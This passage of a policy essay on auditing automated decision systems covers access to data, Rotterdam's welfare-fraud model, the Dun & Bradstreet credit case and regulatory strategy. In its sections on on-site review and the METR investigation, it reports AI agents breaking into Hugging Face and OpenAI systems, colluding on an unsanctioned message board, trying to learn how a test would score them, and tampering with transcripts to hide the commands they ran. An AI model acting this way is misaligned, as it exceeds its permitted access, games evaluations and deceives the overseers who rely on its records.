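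Even a large set of records can mislead an auditor if something is missing from it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with good data, then spoiled the data in several ways. They trained one model to predict whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, using records of nearly 26,000 people, and another to predict whether low-income residents of New York State had public health insurance, using about 222,000 records. They set aside 30% of each set of records for the audit and measured the gap between racial groups.

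Estimates from samples of fewer than 1,000 people were unreliable and sometimes reversed the difference between groups. In the parole example, the model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by about 7 percentage points. But in more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 and 25% of the samples of 500, the estimated rate was higher for white people.

Missing inputs caused problems when the auditor had to rerun the records through the model. In the insurance example, estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed just two or three of the least important inputs. Losing an important one could make a large gap look small. An auditor who has never seen the full list of inputs can't tell that one is missing, so even a black-box audit may need some documentation of the model's inputs.

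Zaccour and colleagues also deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, since such groups often have less complete records. This made fair models look biased and strongly biased ones look slightly fairer.

Synthetic data gave the worst results. A company that doesn't want to share real records can use software to generate artificial ones with similar statistics. Zaccour and colleagues tested four ways of generating such records. One made the groups look equal whether the real gap was large or small, and the other three also understated real gaps. The researchers conclude that synthetic records should not replace real ones in a fairness audit. The finding is relevant to New York City, whose rules let auditors use synthetic test data when real records are scarce.

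When the auditor had individual records but no access to the model or its outputs, the researchers rebuilt the model from a description of its design. This could work, but in the parole example it needed about 160% more data. A wrong or incomplete description would make the results misleading.

By contrast, auditors could usually measure the gap between groups accurately from each group's counts of right and wrong decisions, even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it compared how the childcare benefits model had treated men and women. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But counts don't show why a gap exists, or anything about a group that nobody counted.

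These simulations used fairly simple models that gave yes-or-no predictions, and everybody's race was on record. Most employers' data will be worse.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam provides a rare chance to compare what different kinds of access revealed about a real system. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Each year it investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

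Journalists from Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. They made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city that agreed to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city handed over the model itself after the journalists raised the prospect of going to court. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file with the charts also contained the data, without names or addresses. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* quotes the city as admitting that "this should not have happened".

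The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person. Each tree was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The journalists wanted to know whether being a woman raised a person's score. Comparing women's scores with men's could have misled them, because the women in the data might also have been younger, and youth also raised the score. So they made two copies of the data, recorded everybody as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the recorded sex.

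They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch, among others. Dutch skills are a common proxy for ethnicity. But the journalists did not need the model's parameters for this comparison. Anybody who could submit invented recipients and see their scores could have made it, given the list of inputs and some realistic people to submit. Other discoveries needed different material:

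| What the journalists learned | What they needed |
|---|---|
| Recorded sex could change a person's score | Queries with scores, the list of inputs and realistic records |
| The score depended partly on caseworkers' impressions, including of people's appearance | The list of inputs |
| The city had written a test for bias but never used it | The code, and an answer from the city |
| The model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud | The city's internal evaluation |
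| The "fraud" that the model learned to predict included honest mistakes | Information about the labels in the training data |
| How the trees combined a person's answers into a score | The model file |

Nearly all of this depended on outside-the-box access, and only the last row strictly required the model's internals. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that outputs alone are not enough, but suggests that documents and data may matter more than parameters for a system like Rotterdam's. Without the list of inputs, an auditor would probably not have thought to check whether caseworkers' remarks about a person's appearance affected their score.

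Outsiders had also criticised the system before the journalists obtained it. Rotterdam's own Court of Audit examined the inputs and warned that fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that some of its data risked biased results and that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it stopped because its own checks had found bias it could not remove. The two accounts may both be true, and in either case the city stopped using the model before any outsider had published an analysis of its internals.

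Few investigators get even this much access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes a fraud-detection system in Michigan that wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people and had an error rate of 93%. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for some of them still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, obtained contracts that required a different vendor to test its fraud software. When the group asked for the test results, which would have been a modest form of outside-the-box access, agencies resisted or called them confidential. Feathers reports that agencies also regularly refuse his own requests, citing trade secrecy.

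Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's model, code and training data, but it could not check whether the city wrongly suspected women more often than men, because the city would not release the results of its investigations for each group. The journalists' data also covered only people whom the city had already investigated, who were not typical of welfare recipients. ProPublica could not see inside COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending, but it was able to compare wrongful predictions by race because it had public records of each person's score and of who was later arrested again.

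## Giving access without exposing secrets or personal data

When an auditor asks for records, companies worry about a leak like Rotterdam's accidental release of its training data, because the records describe customers and applicants who never agreed to an audit.

They also have commercial reasons to refuse. Goyal and colleagues point out that even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to work out some of its characteristics, extract its training data, train an imitation on its answers or learn to get past its safeguards. Disclosure can also make fraud detection less effective, because if claimants learn that a model ignores claims below €500, some will claim €499.

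These are good reasons to control access. But a company can also use secrecy to hide its mistakes, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what has to stay secret.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Trade secrets are only a small obstacle for a European data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs and whose staff must keep it confidential. Deciding what to tell the person the automated decision was about is harder. The EU Court of Justice addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

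A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court. It had already told CK her score and that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the court ruled in her favour. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new.

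CK challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert said she needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To check whether this information was true, she would also need the scores the company had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. She had reason to check, because the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

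The company considered the formula its secret, and the other scores were other people's personal data. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what to do, and its answer amounts to a procedure:

1. The person asks how the company used their data. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula is not an explanation, but it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.
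2. If the company believes that this information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court.
3. The authority or court weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see.

A country can't skip the last step. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

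In 2017 ITPro quoted Wachter as wanting a trusted third party that could "go in and see whether the system is actually transparent and fair". The Austrian procedure stops the company from making the final decision on secrecy, which was one purpose of her proposal, but it doesn't require anybody to test the system. The authority sees material about one person's case, after that person has made a request and the company has objected, and decides only how much to disclose. An official might notice that the formula penalises certain districts, but doesn't have to check for this.

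The procedure also needs staff. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more questions about when and how companies should refer material, and notes the extra burden on authorities. CK had won in court more than five years before the CJEU ruled, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling to her case.

### Testing for racial bias when nobody has recorded race

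An auditor can't compare how software treats ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from using data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. It does not restrict data on sex and age in the same way, so European auditors can compare men with women far more easily than they can compare ethnic groups.

The ban has exceptions, including explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because European regulators doubt that job applicants feel free to refuse. The AI Act added an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to other AI systems. Under the original conditions, a company can use sensitive data only if other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not work. It must also protect the sensitive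 data, delete them afterwards and keep them from other parties. Read strictly, the last condition lets a company test itself but stops it from showing the same data to an independent auditor, though it could still give the auditor totals for each group.

Where the law allows it, the simplest way to learn applicants' race is to ask them. But most of the applicants that Bommasani and colleagues studied had not stated their race, and employers decided whether pymetrics asked. If the employers that ask are also the most careful about bias, the records that include race will make the software look fairer than it is.

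An auditor can instead infer race. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods, because US law forbids lenders to ask for most kinds of loan. Even random errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a quarter of the people whom the auditor puts in each group belong to the other:

Labelled A: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

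Labelled B: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%

The true impact ratio is 0.67, but the auditor would find 0.82, so the tool would pass the four-fifths rule. Non-random errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the auditor guesses race from addresses and the software penalises the same addresses, the comparison partly measures neighbourhoods instead of race. Guessing doesn't avoid the privacy problem in Europe either, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same protection as data that record it directly.

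Another solution is to involve a body that already holds the sensitive data. The organisation under audit sends a statistics office its list of people and decisions. The office matches the list with its own records and releases only totals for each group, so the organisation never learns anyone's ethnic origin and the auditor never sees a name. The Dutch statistics office did this for the student-grant algorithm described earlier.

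This avoids guesswork, but the office's categories may not fit the question. Dutch statistics classify people by where they and their parents were born. A Black student whose parents were born in the Netherlands therefore counts as Dutch, and any discrimination against her because of her skin colour is hidden in the majority's figures. The office also has to withhold totals for very small groups because they could identify individuals. Even so, where a country has such records, using them to check selection rates seems better than guessing.

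### Controlling what an examiner can take away

Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by letting an examiner see material without keeping it. In an on-site review, the examiner works at the company's offices, on its equipment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an on-site review that the evaluator METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

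On-site work makes it harder for auditors to recheck their findings. METR's investigators could not repeat some of their early experiments when OpenAI later gave them more complete data, and they admit that they no longer remember every search they ran during their first visit. Keeping a copy of the evidence, or at least a full record of the work, reduces this problem.

With remote access, the examiner connects from elsewhere and the company logs each query. The log discourages theft, but it also shows the company what the examiner suspects. An independent body could keep the log instead. Whether the examiner works remotely or on site, a low speed limit can make a large audit impossible. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

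In a secure data room, a neutral host holds the records. Researchers run their analysis there and take away only results that the host has checked for personal details. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, and its rules allow for such secure environments. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider a similar right for research on hiring software, since they know of no workable way to get data from other vendors.

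#### What a cryptographic proof can establish

All these arrangements still require somebody outside the company to see the secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model. For a credit score, it would work like this:

1. The company publishes a "commitment", a short code calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the company can't later swap in a different model that matches it.
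2. The company runs an applicant's data through the model and gets a score.
3. Its computer produces a proof that the committed model gives this score for these data.
4. The applicant, an auditor or a court checks the proof with a public program.

This would help show whether a reported answer is the model's real answer to that input or its answer to a different one, a problem that Goyal and colleagues studied. A lender also could no longer show an auditor a fair model and use a harsher one on customers if it had to prove both sets of results against the same commitment. This could also have helped CK. If Dun & Bradstreet had committed to the model behind the phone operator's refusal, it could not have proved that the same model, given the same data, produced the favourable score it sent her.

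A decision can be unfair even if its proof is valid. The committed model might penalise people for living in a poor district, and the proof would show only that it did so consistently. The applicant's data might be wrong. An employee might ignore the score, or a separate rule might override it. The company might also produce proofs only for the cases it wants outsiders to check, unless a law required one for every decision.

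A company can use the same technique to prove an impact ratio without revealing anyone's record. The proof guarantees only that the ratio is correct for the records the company committed to, so it would still be valid if the company had left out half the Black applicants it rejected. To check the records themselves, an auditor would have to compare a sample of them with another source, such as the applicants.

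Cryptography also cannot correct a record that was false from the start. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had tampered with the system so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. A cryptographic commitment made as each line was written would have preserved the false lines along with the true ones.

Generating a proof also takes far more computing than making the decision. That may be practical for a small credit model, but a 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. For most audits of hiring or benefits software, inspecting the model and records confidentially would cost less and let auditors answer more questions.

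### Two agreements and what they allowed

The contract between examiner and company can matter as much as the technology. Bommasani and colleagues print their agreement with pymetrics in full, and METR describes its terms with OpenAI in detail.

| | pymetrics study | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the software rejects the same people everywhere, and how it treats different groups | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July 2026 |
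| Time | Access to the data until the end of 2025 | Three investigators on site for six days, over three visits |
| Evidence | Records of 4.2 million applications, without names | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Company's rights before publication | 30 days to review the text and delete its confidential information | Removal of any non-public information |
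| Afterwards | The researchers had to delete the data | METR could publish the general scope and terms |

#### The pymetrics agreement

The agreement defined confidential information narrowly, as material that a party had supplied in writing, marked as confidential and not made public. Pymetrics also had to let the researchers publish enough about the data to report their results completely and accurately. The company could ask for another 30 days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper mention its efforts, but it could not remove the findings.

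The researchers were therefore free to report that the software had disadvantaged Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test. Missing data, rather than the contract, was the main reason they couldn't answer other questions, such as whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

The terms still gave pymetrics some protection. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so pymetrics could have stopped the study early. The university had to cover pymetrics' losses if anyone brought a claim over its handling of the data, a risk that a small charity or newsroom might not be able to take. The researchers could not pass the data on, so other experts can't repeat the analysis without asking the company for access.

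#### The OpenAI investigation

METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated test would score them.

The investigators could say much less about OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not query the main model involved, though OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers' access to the model.

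The short visits also affected the quality of the evidence. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found many mistakes in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

METR found a good way to check whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. During the second visit, with about 285 transcripts, this test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing. METR said so in its draft, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some METR already had. METR then sampled another 100 messages and could identify the likely author of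 all but one in the enlarged set. Auditors of hiring software could similarly ask a sample of applicants for their rejection letters and look for those people in the employer's records.

OpenAI used its right to redact to remove some information about how the main model had been trained and used. It also allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, though METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions, but readers have to take METR's word for this. The procedure in the Austrian credit case suggests a better rule, under which the company would show a disputed passage to a neutral person, who would decide whether it had to stay secret.

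METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, required by law for serious incidents if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has described a fuller inquiry that could take weeks or months and would cover causes in training and whether the developer's fixes would work. It sees narrower investigations as a way to establish basic facts sooner.

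Examiners who depend on a company's goodwill remain under pressure even when the terms of access are generous. METR admits that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will make other vendors less willing to share data. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a vendor could not respond to an unwelcome finding by refusing the next request.

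## Combining complaints, standards and inspections

A regulator with a legal right of access still has to decide which companies to examine and how hard to press them. Few people think it should rely only on complaints or only on inspections, and Shavell recommended using both liability and regulation. But a regulator that does a little of everything may do all of it badly, so supporters of a mixed approach have to say which method comes first and what should trigger the next.

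### Persuasion first, then pressure

The best-known answer comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators and academics had long argued over whether companies obey only when threatened or respond better to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that companies, and the people inside them, respond to both threats and persuasion, so a regulator should trust a company until it cheats, punish it when it does, and forgive it once it complies.

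Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already argued that it suits regulators even if companies care only about money. Braithwaite came to it through years of interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work. He found that nursing home managers often took costly steps to comply with rules that nobody would have enforced.

Persuasion also takes less time than prosecution. An inspector who prosecutes every breach spends time in court that could go to inspecting other companies. Managers who already want to do the right thing resent being treated as crooks, and some stop cooperating. Punishment encourages companies to look for loopholes, which regulators then close with ever more detailed rules. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion was especially important where technology changes faster than the rules can.

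If persuasion fails, the regulator needs something stronger. They drew the options as a pyramid, because regulators should use the upper steps least:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Suspension of the company's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The number of steps matters because a regulator that can only shut a business down will rarely dare to do it, and the business knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite say this pyramid might not suit banking or affirmative action, so regulators of credit and hiring software would need their own. Under the GDPR, a pyramid might start with a request for a tool's results, followed by an order to produce them, a reprimand, a fine and a ban on using the data. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on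 how fines relate to their other powers.

Under New York City's "education-first approach" to its hiring law, the city could impose fines, but employers had little reason to expect one. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. This was one official's impression, and the proportions may be quite different for software.

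An employer that means well may still use an automated system that rejects people unfairly, because nobody has compared its results for different groups. Persuasion achieves little until somebody makes that comparison, so the regulator should probably start by asking for each group's results.

Inspections and complaints can also make each other more effective. In almost every inspection that Braithwaite and his colleagues saw in American and Australian nursing homes, a staff member gave the team a useful tip. Friendly inspectors heard more than stern ones. Similarly, an engineer at a software vendor might tell an inspector about a test that the company had concealed, and the inspector could have chosen that vendor based on a few complaints.

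There is less evidence that the whole approach works than its fame suggests. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some of those with the most drastic powers hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether these regulators achieved more than the others. *Responsive regulation*, an overview on Braithwaite's website, lists later studies that he considers favourable. One, a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues, found that combinations of measures worked more consistently than single ones. But Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice. He suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want.

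Escalation also requires the regulator to deal with the same company repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a company which cares only about profit, and expects to meet the regulator once, will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion. Large vendors and banks will meet their regulators again, but a small employer may reasonably expect to hear from one at most once.

### How many people are harmed before anyone acts?

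The right mixture depends heavily on how many victims complain. A rough calculation shows how heavily, using these assumptions:

- A faulty system wrongs 500 people a month.
- The regulator acts after 20 complaints, and the harm stops at once.
- Either 1 victim in 130 complains, which is the ratio Weil reported for American overtime violations, or 1 in 2,000 does, which is an invented figure for a fault that is harder to see.
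- An inspector visits once a year and has an 80% chance of finding the fault each time.

If the regulator relies on complaints, the number of people wronged before it acts is the number of complaints it needs multiplied by the number of victims per complaint:

20 × 130 = 2,600 people, which takes 5.2 months

20 × 2,000 = 40,000 people, which takes 80 months

If it relies on inspections, the fault can begin at any time between two visits, so the next visit is six months away on average. The inspector sometimes misses the fault, and the harm then continues for at least another year. Finding it takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 visits on average, or a quarter of a visit more than the minimum:

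6 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 months

9 × 500 = 4,500 people

The two methods do equally well when 20 complaints arrive just as the 4,500th person is wronged:

4,500 ÷ 20 = 225

If more than 1 victim in 225 complains, waiting for complaints stops the harm sooner. If fewer do, the yearly inspection is better.

A regulator that uses both can act on whichever comes first. At the higher complaint rate, there is a 35% chance that an inspector finds the fault before the 20th complaint arrives, and this saves 2.6 months on average when it happens. The expected delay therefore falls by 0.9 months:

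| | 1 in 130 complains | 1 in 2,000 complains |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 2,600 people | 40,000 people |
| Yearly inspection only | 4,500 people | 4,500 people |
| Both | About 2,150 people | About 4,500 people |

Adding inspections makes a modest difference when people complain often and a very large one when they don't. A regulator rarely knows the complaint rate in advance, so it has good reason to fund some inspections even if complaints seem to be working.

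But assuming yearly inspections is generous, since American safety regulators reach fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. If the inspector came once every ten years, the average delay would be 90 months and 45,000 people would be wronged. Acting on complaints would then do slightly better, even with a complaint rate of only 1 in 2,000.

The break-even rate also depends on the size of the system. If it wronged 5,000 people a month, 20 complaints would arrive ten times faster but the inspector would come no sooner, so the break-even rate would fall to 1 in 2,250. If it wronged 50 people a month, the rate would rise to about 1 in 23. Complaints therefore work best against big systems, as long as somebody counts them together, which the offices that handled Robodebt complaints did not do.

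The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Regulators take time to act. In this example, a delay of two years, as in the Uber case, would mean another 12,000 victims.
- An inspector who misses a fault once may miss it every year. If the standard only requires impact ratios, no number of visits will reveal that software keeps rejecting the same people everywhere.
- Inspections cost money even when nothing is wrong, and mistaken complaints use up investigators' time.
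- The prospect of a visit may stop companies from causing harm in the first place, and the workplace inspections in California probably did reduce injuries.

It also counts every wrong equally, although losing a job matters more than losing a €10 phone contract.

### Which decisions need which kind of oversight

Four things affect the choice between acting on complaints and inspecting in advance: whether the person affected can see the fault, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can put it right afterwards, and how much an inspection costs. The entries below are judgements based on the cases described earlier.

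| Decision | Can the person see the fault? | How many people can one fault reach? | Can it be put right? | Cost of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Often, and at once | Everyone who works through the platform | Access yes, lost income partly | Moderate |
| Credit | A refusal, but rarely an unfair price | Every customer of a lender or credit bureau | Often, if someone acts quickly | Fairly low, since lenders keep good records |
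| Hiring | A rejection, but not its cause | Applicants to every employer that uses the tool | Rarely, since someone else has the job | Low for selection rates if employers record race and sex, otherwise high |
| Welfare-fraud scoring | A debt or a home visit, but not the score | Every claimant | The money yes, the distress no | Fairly low, since one agency holds most of the records |

Account suspensions are the decisions best suited to oversight through complaints, provided the regulator is ready to halt the software while it investigates. An occasional inspection could check whether the people who supposedly review suspensions ever overturn one.

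Credit needs a more even mixture of complaints and inspections. A borrower can ask for the data behind a refusal and may notice a mistake in it, as OQ thought she had in SCHUFA's data. But a borrower charged an unfairly high rate may not know it, and only a comparison of many borrowers would show it. Complaints can deal with errors in a person's file, while inspectors examine the formula and the prices.

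Complaints should have a smaller role in overseeing hiring. New York received two in two years, which is too few to base oversight on. A legislator could require vendors and employers to file results for each position, and inspectors could then check a sample of the filings and visit the employers with the worst figures. Any complaints would still help inspectors choose which employers to visit.

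The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest for welfare-fraud scoring. Claimants can't switch to another provider, and a wrong accusation can ruin them. One agency usually holds the data and the results, so a trial like Amsterdam's is practical. The agency would still need an office that pools complaints about debts and investigations, because a trial can't reveal a fault that appears years later.

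### What regulators are starting to do

The EDPB announced in November 2026 that its 2027 coordinated action would cover automated decisions in recruitment. Each year, national authorities that choose to take part examine the same question at the same time. This time they will look at tools that screen candidates, and at how employers respect the GDPR right not to face a solely automated decision and the related right of access.

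The 2025 action, on the right to have data erased, gives some idea of what to expect. Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 organisations responded, according to *EU Tightens GDPR Erasure and Transparency* (2026). Nine authorities opened or continued investigations. This pattern resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with many questions at the bottom and few formal cases above them. Such actions also produce information about companies that nobody has complained about, which regulators need to oversee hiring.

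The 2027 action may still miss discrimination. An employer whose recruiters genuinely review every application could satisfy both rights while using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.7. Authorities would also have to ask for selection rates, which many European employers can't break down by ethnic origin.

In July 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers, published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which examines AI in retail finance. The review came after members of parliament criticised regulators (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). It recommends that the FCA move from occasional, document-based checks of single firms towards nearly continuous monitoring of the whole market. Software would pool complaints, prices and customers' outcomes from many firms and flag unusual patterns, but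 human supervisors would decide whether to intervene.

Pooling complaints across firms could make them much more useful. Suppose ten lenders buy the same faulty credit model and each receives two complaints. A regulator that sees all 20 has much more reason to suspect the model than a lender that sees only two. Mills also warns that firms with similar models might all withdraw services from the same kind of customer. Nobody could detect that by inspecting one lender, just as nobody could tell from one employer's records that pymetrics was rejecting the same people elsewhere.

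Such monitoring requires firms to send the regulator timely data in a consistent format. Mills expects smaller firms to need longer to adapt, and wants the FCA to take care that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risks. These recommendations are not policy. In remarks quoted by the FCA, its chair thanked Mills and said the recommendations build on work already under way, but did not promise to adopt them. In October the FCA used persuasion, the bottom step of the pyramid, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision and its testing with firms.

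#### Incident reports

Companies can be required to report incidents themselves. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a provider that learns of a serious incident will normally have 15 days to tell the authorities. Employers and other users who discover one will have to report it too. The GDPR already requires organisations to report many data security breaches, but that duty doesn't cover a model that unfairly rejects thousands of people while their data stays secure.

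These reports could stop harm far sooner than complaints. If the company in the calculation found and reported its own fault after two months, it would have wronged 1,000 people by then. But discrimination is harder to notice than an incident such as a crash, because a gap in selection rates appears only when somebody calculates it, so a company that never does so has nothing to report.

A reporting duty can even discourage testing, much as fear of lawsuits leads companies to run their tests through lawyers. Legislators could deal with this by requiring tests as well as reports. Ayres and Braithwaite's principle of forgiveness also suggests treating a company that reports and repairs a fault more leniently than one that hides it.

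#### Registers

A public register of algorithms lists the systems that organisations use. People can learn from it that software is making decisions about them, and inspectors can use it to choose which systems to examine. A register doesn't help with systems it omits, and the registers so far have large gaps.

New York City's public agencies report their algorithmic tools every year. The March 2026 report listed a record number, a city spokesperson told City & State (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). But the state comptroller found that the inventory was still incomplete and depended on agencies to report their own tools. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about them. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June, is supposed to evaluate the tools and set up such a process. In August the city said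 it had budgeted for six positions but had no further announcement about the office's work.

Other governments have done no better. The Dutch register was missing nearly all the AI systems in the Court of Audit's 2024 survey. British central departments have had to publish records of their algorithms since 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in January 2025. A longer list would prove little by itself, because nobody knows how many systems are missing. An auditor could estimate that number by checking a random sample of an agency's software contracts against the register.

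Registers of this kind mostly cover public bodies. The AI Act's database will list high-risk products from private vendors, but private employers won't have to register which ones they use. A duty to tell workers directly partly fills that gap, because workers who know about the software can at least start a complaint. Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms and to answer requests from existing workers within 30 working days (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*).

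### Who answers for a failure?

When several bodies each check part of a system, each can assume that another has checked the rest. A company with a certificate, a clean inspection and few complaints could defend itself by citing an examination that had left the main question open, as Australian ministers did when they defended Robodebt.

European law already has such overlaps. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that software which ranks content might sometimes make a "decision" under the GDPR, so it could fall under both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), and under two authorities. They also say that a very large platform which identifies a systemic risk under the DSA will probably have to do an impact assessment under the GDPR. Linking the laws is useful, but somebody still has to act on the assessment.

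Legislators can reduce the confusion by letting many bodies supply evidence and making one of them responsible for deciding by a deadline. In the Uber case, one authority was in charge but had no deadline.

The company should also remain responsible whatever its examiners have said. British financial rules make named senior managers personally accountable, and none of the firms that responded to Mills argued for changing this. Firms stay accountable even if the fault lies in a model they bought. But Mills expects these rules to become harder to apply as software starts to prepare decisions for human approval, or to act alone within set limits, because it may be hard to tell which person was responsible or could have prevented the harm.

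Starting with persuasion creates a more awkward problem, because the regulator gets to know the company. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that the conditions that build cooperation, such as regular contact with the same inspector, also make it easier for the company to win over or bribe the inspector. Rotating inspectors reduces that risk but makes cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to bring in public interest groups. A group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the company, and be able to act against the company on its own. For automated decisions, the group could be a union or a charity. Companies would object to sharing trade secrets with either, so a court or another neutral body might have to decide what the group could see. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that companies can win over these groups too, and they rely on rival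 groups to expose it. That could work for Dutch welfare claimants, since several organisations joined the case against SyRI. It would be harder for rejected job applicants, because few organisations speak for them.
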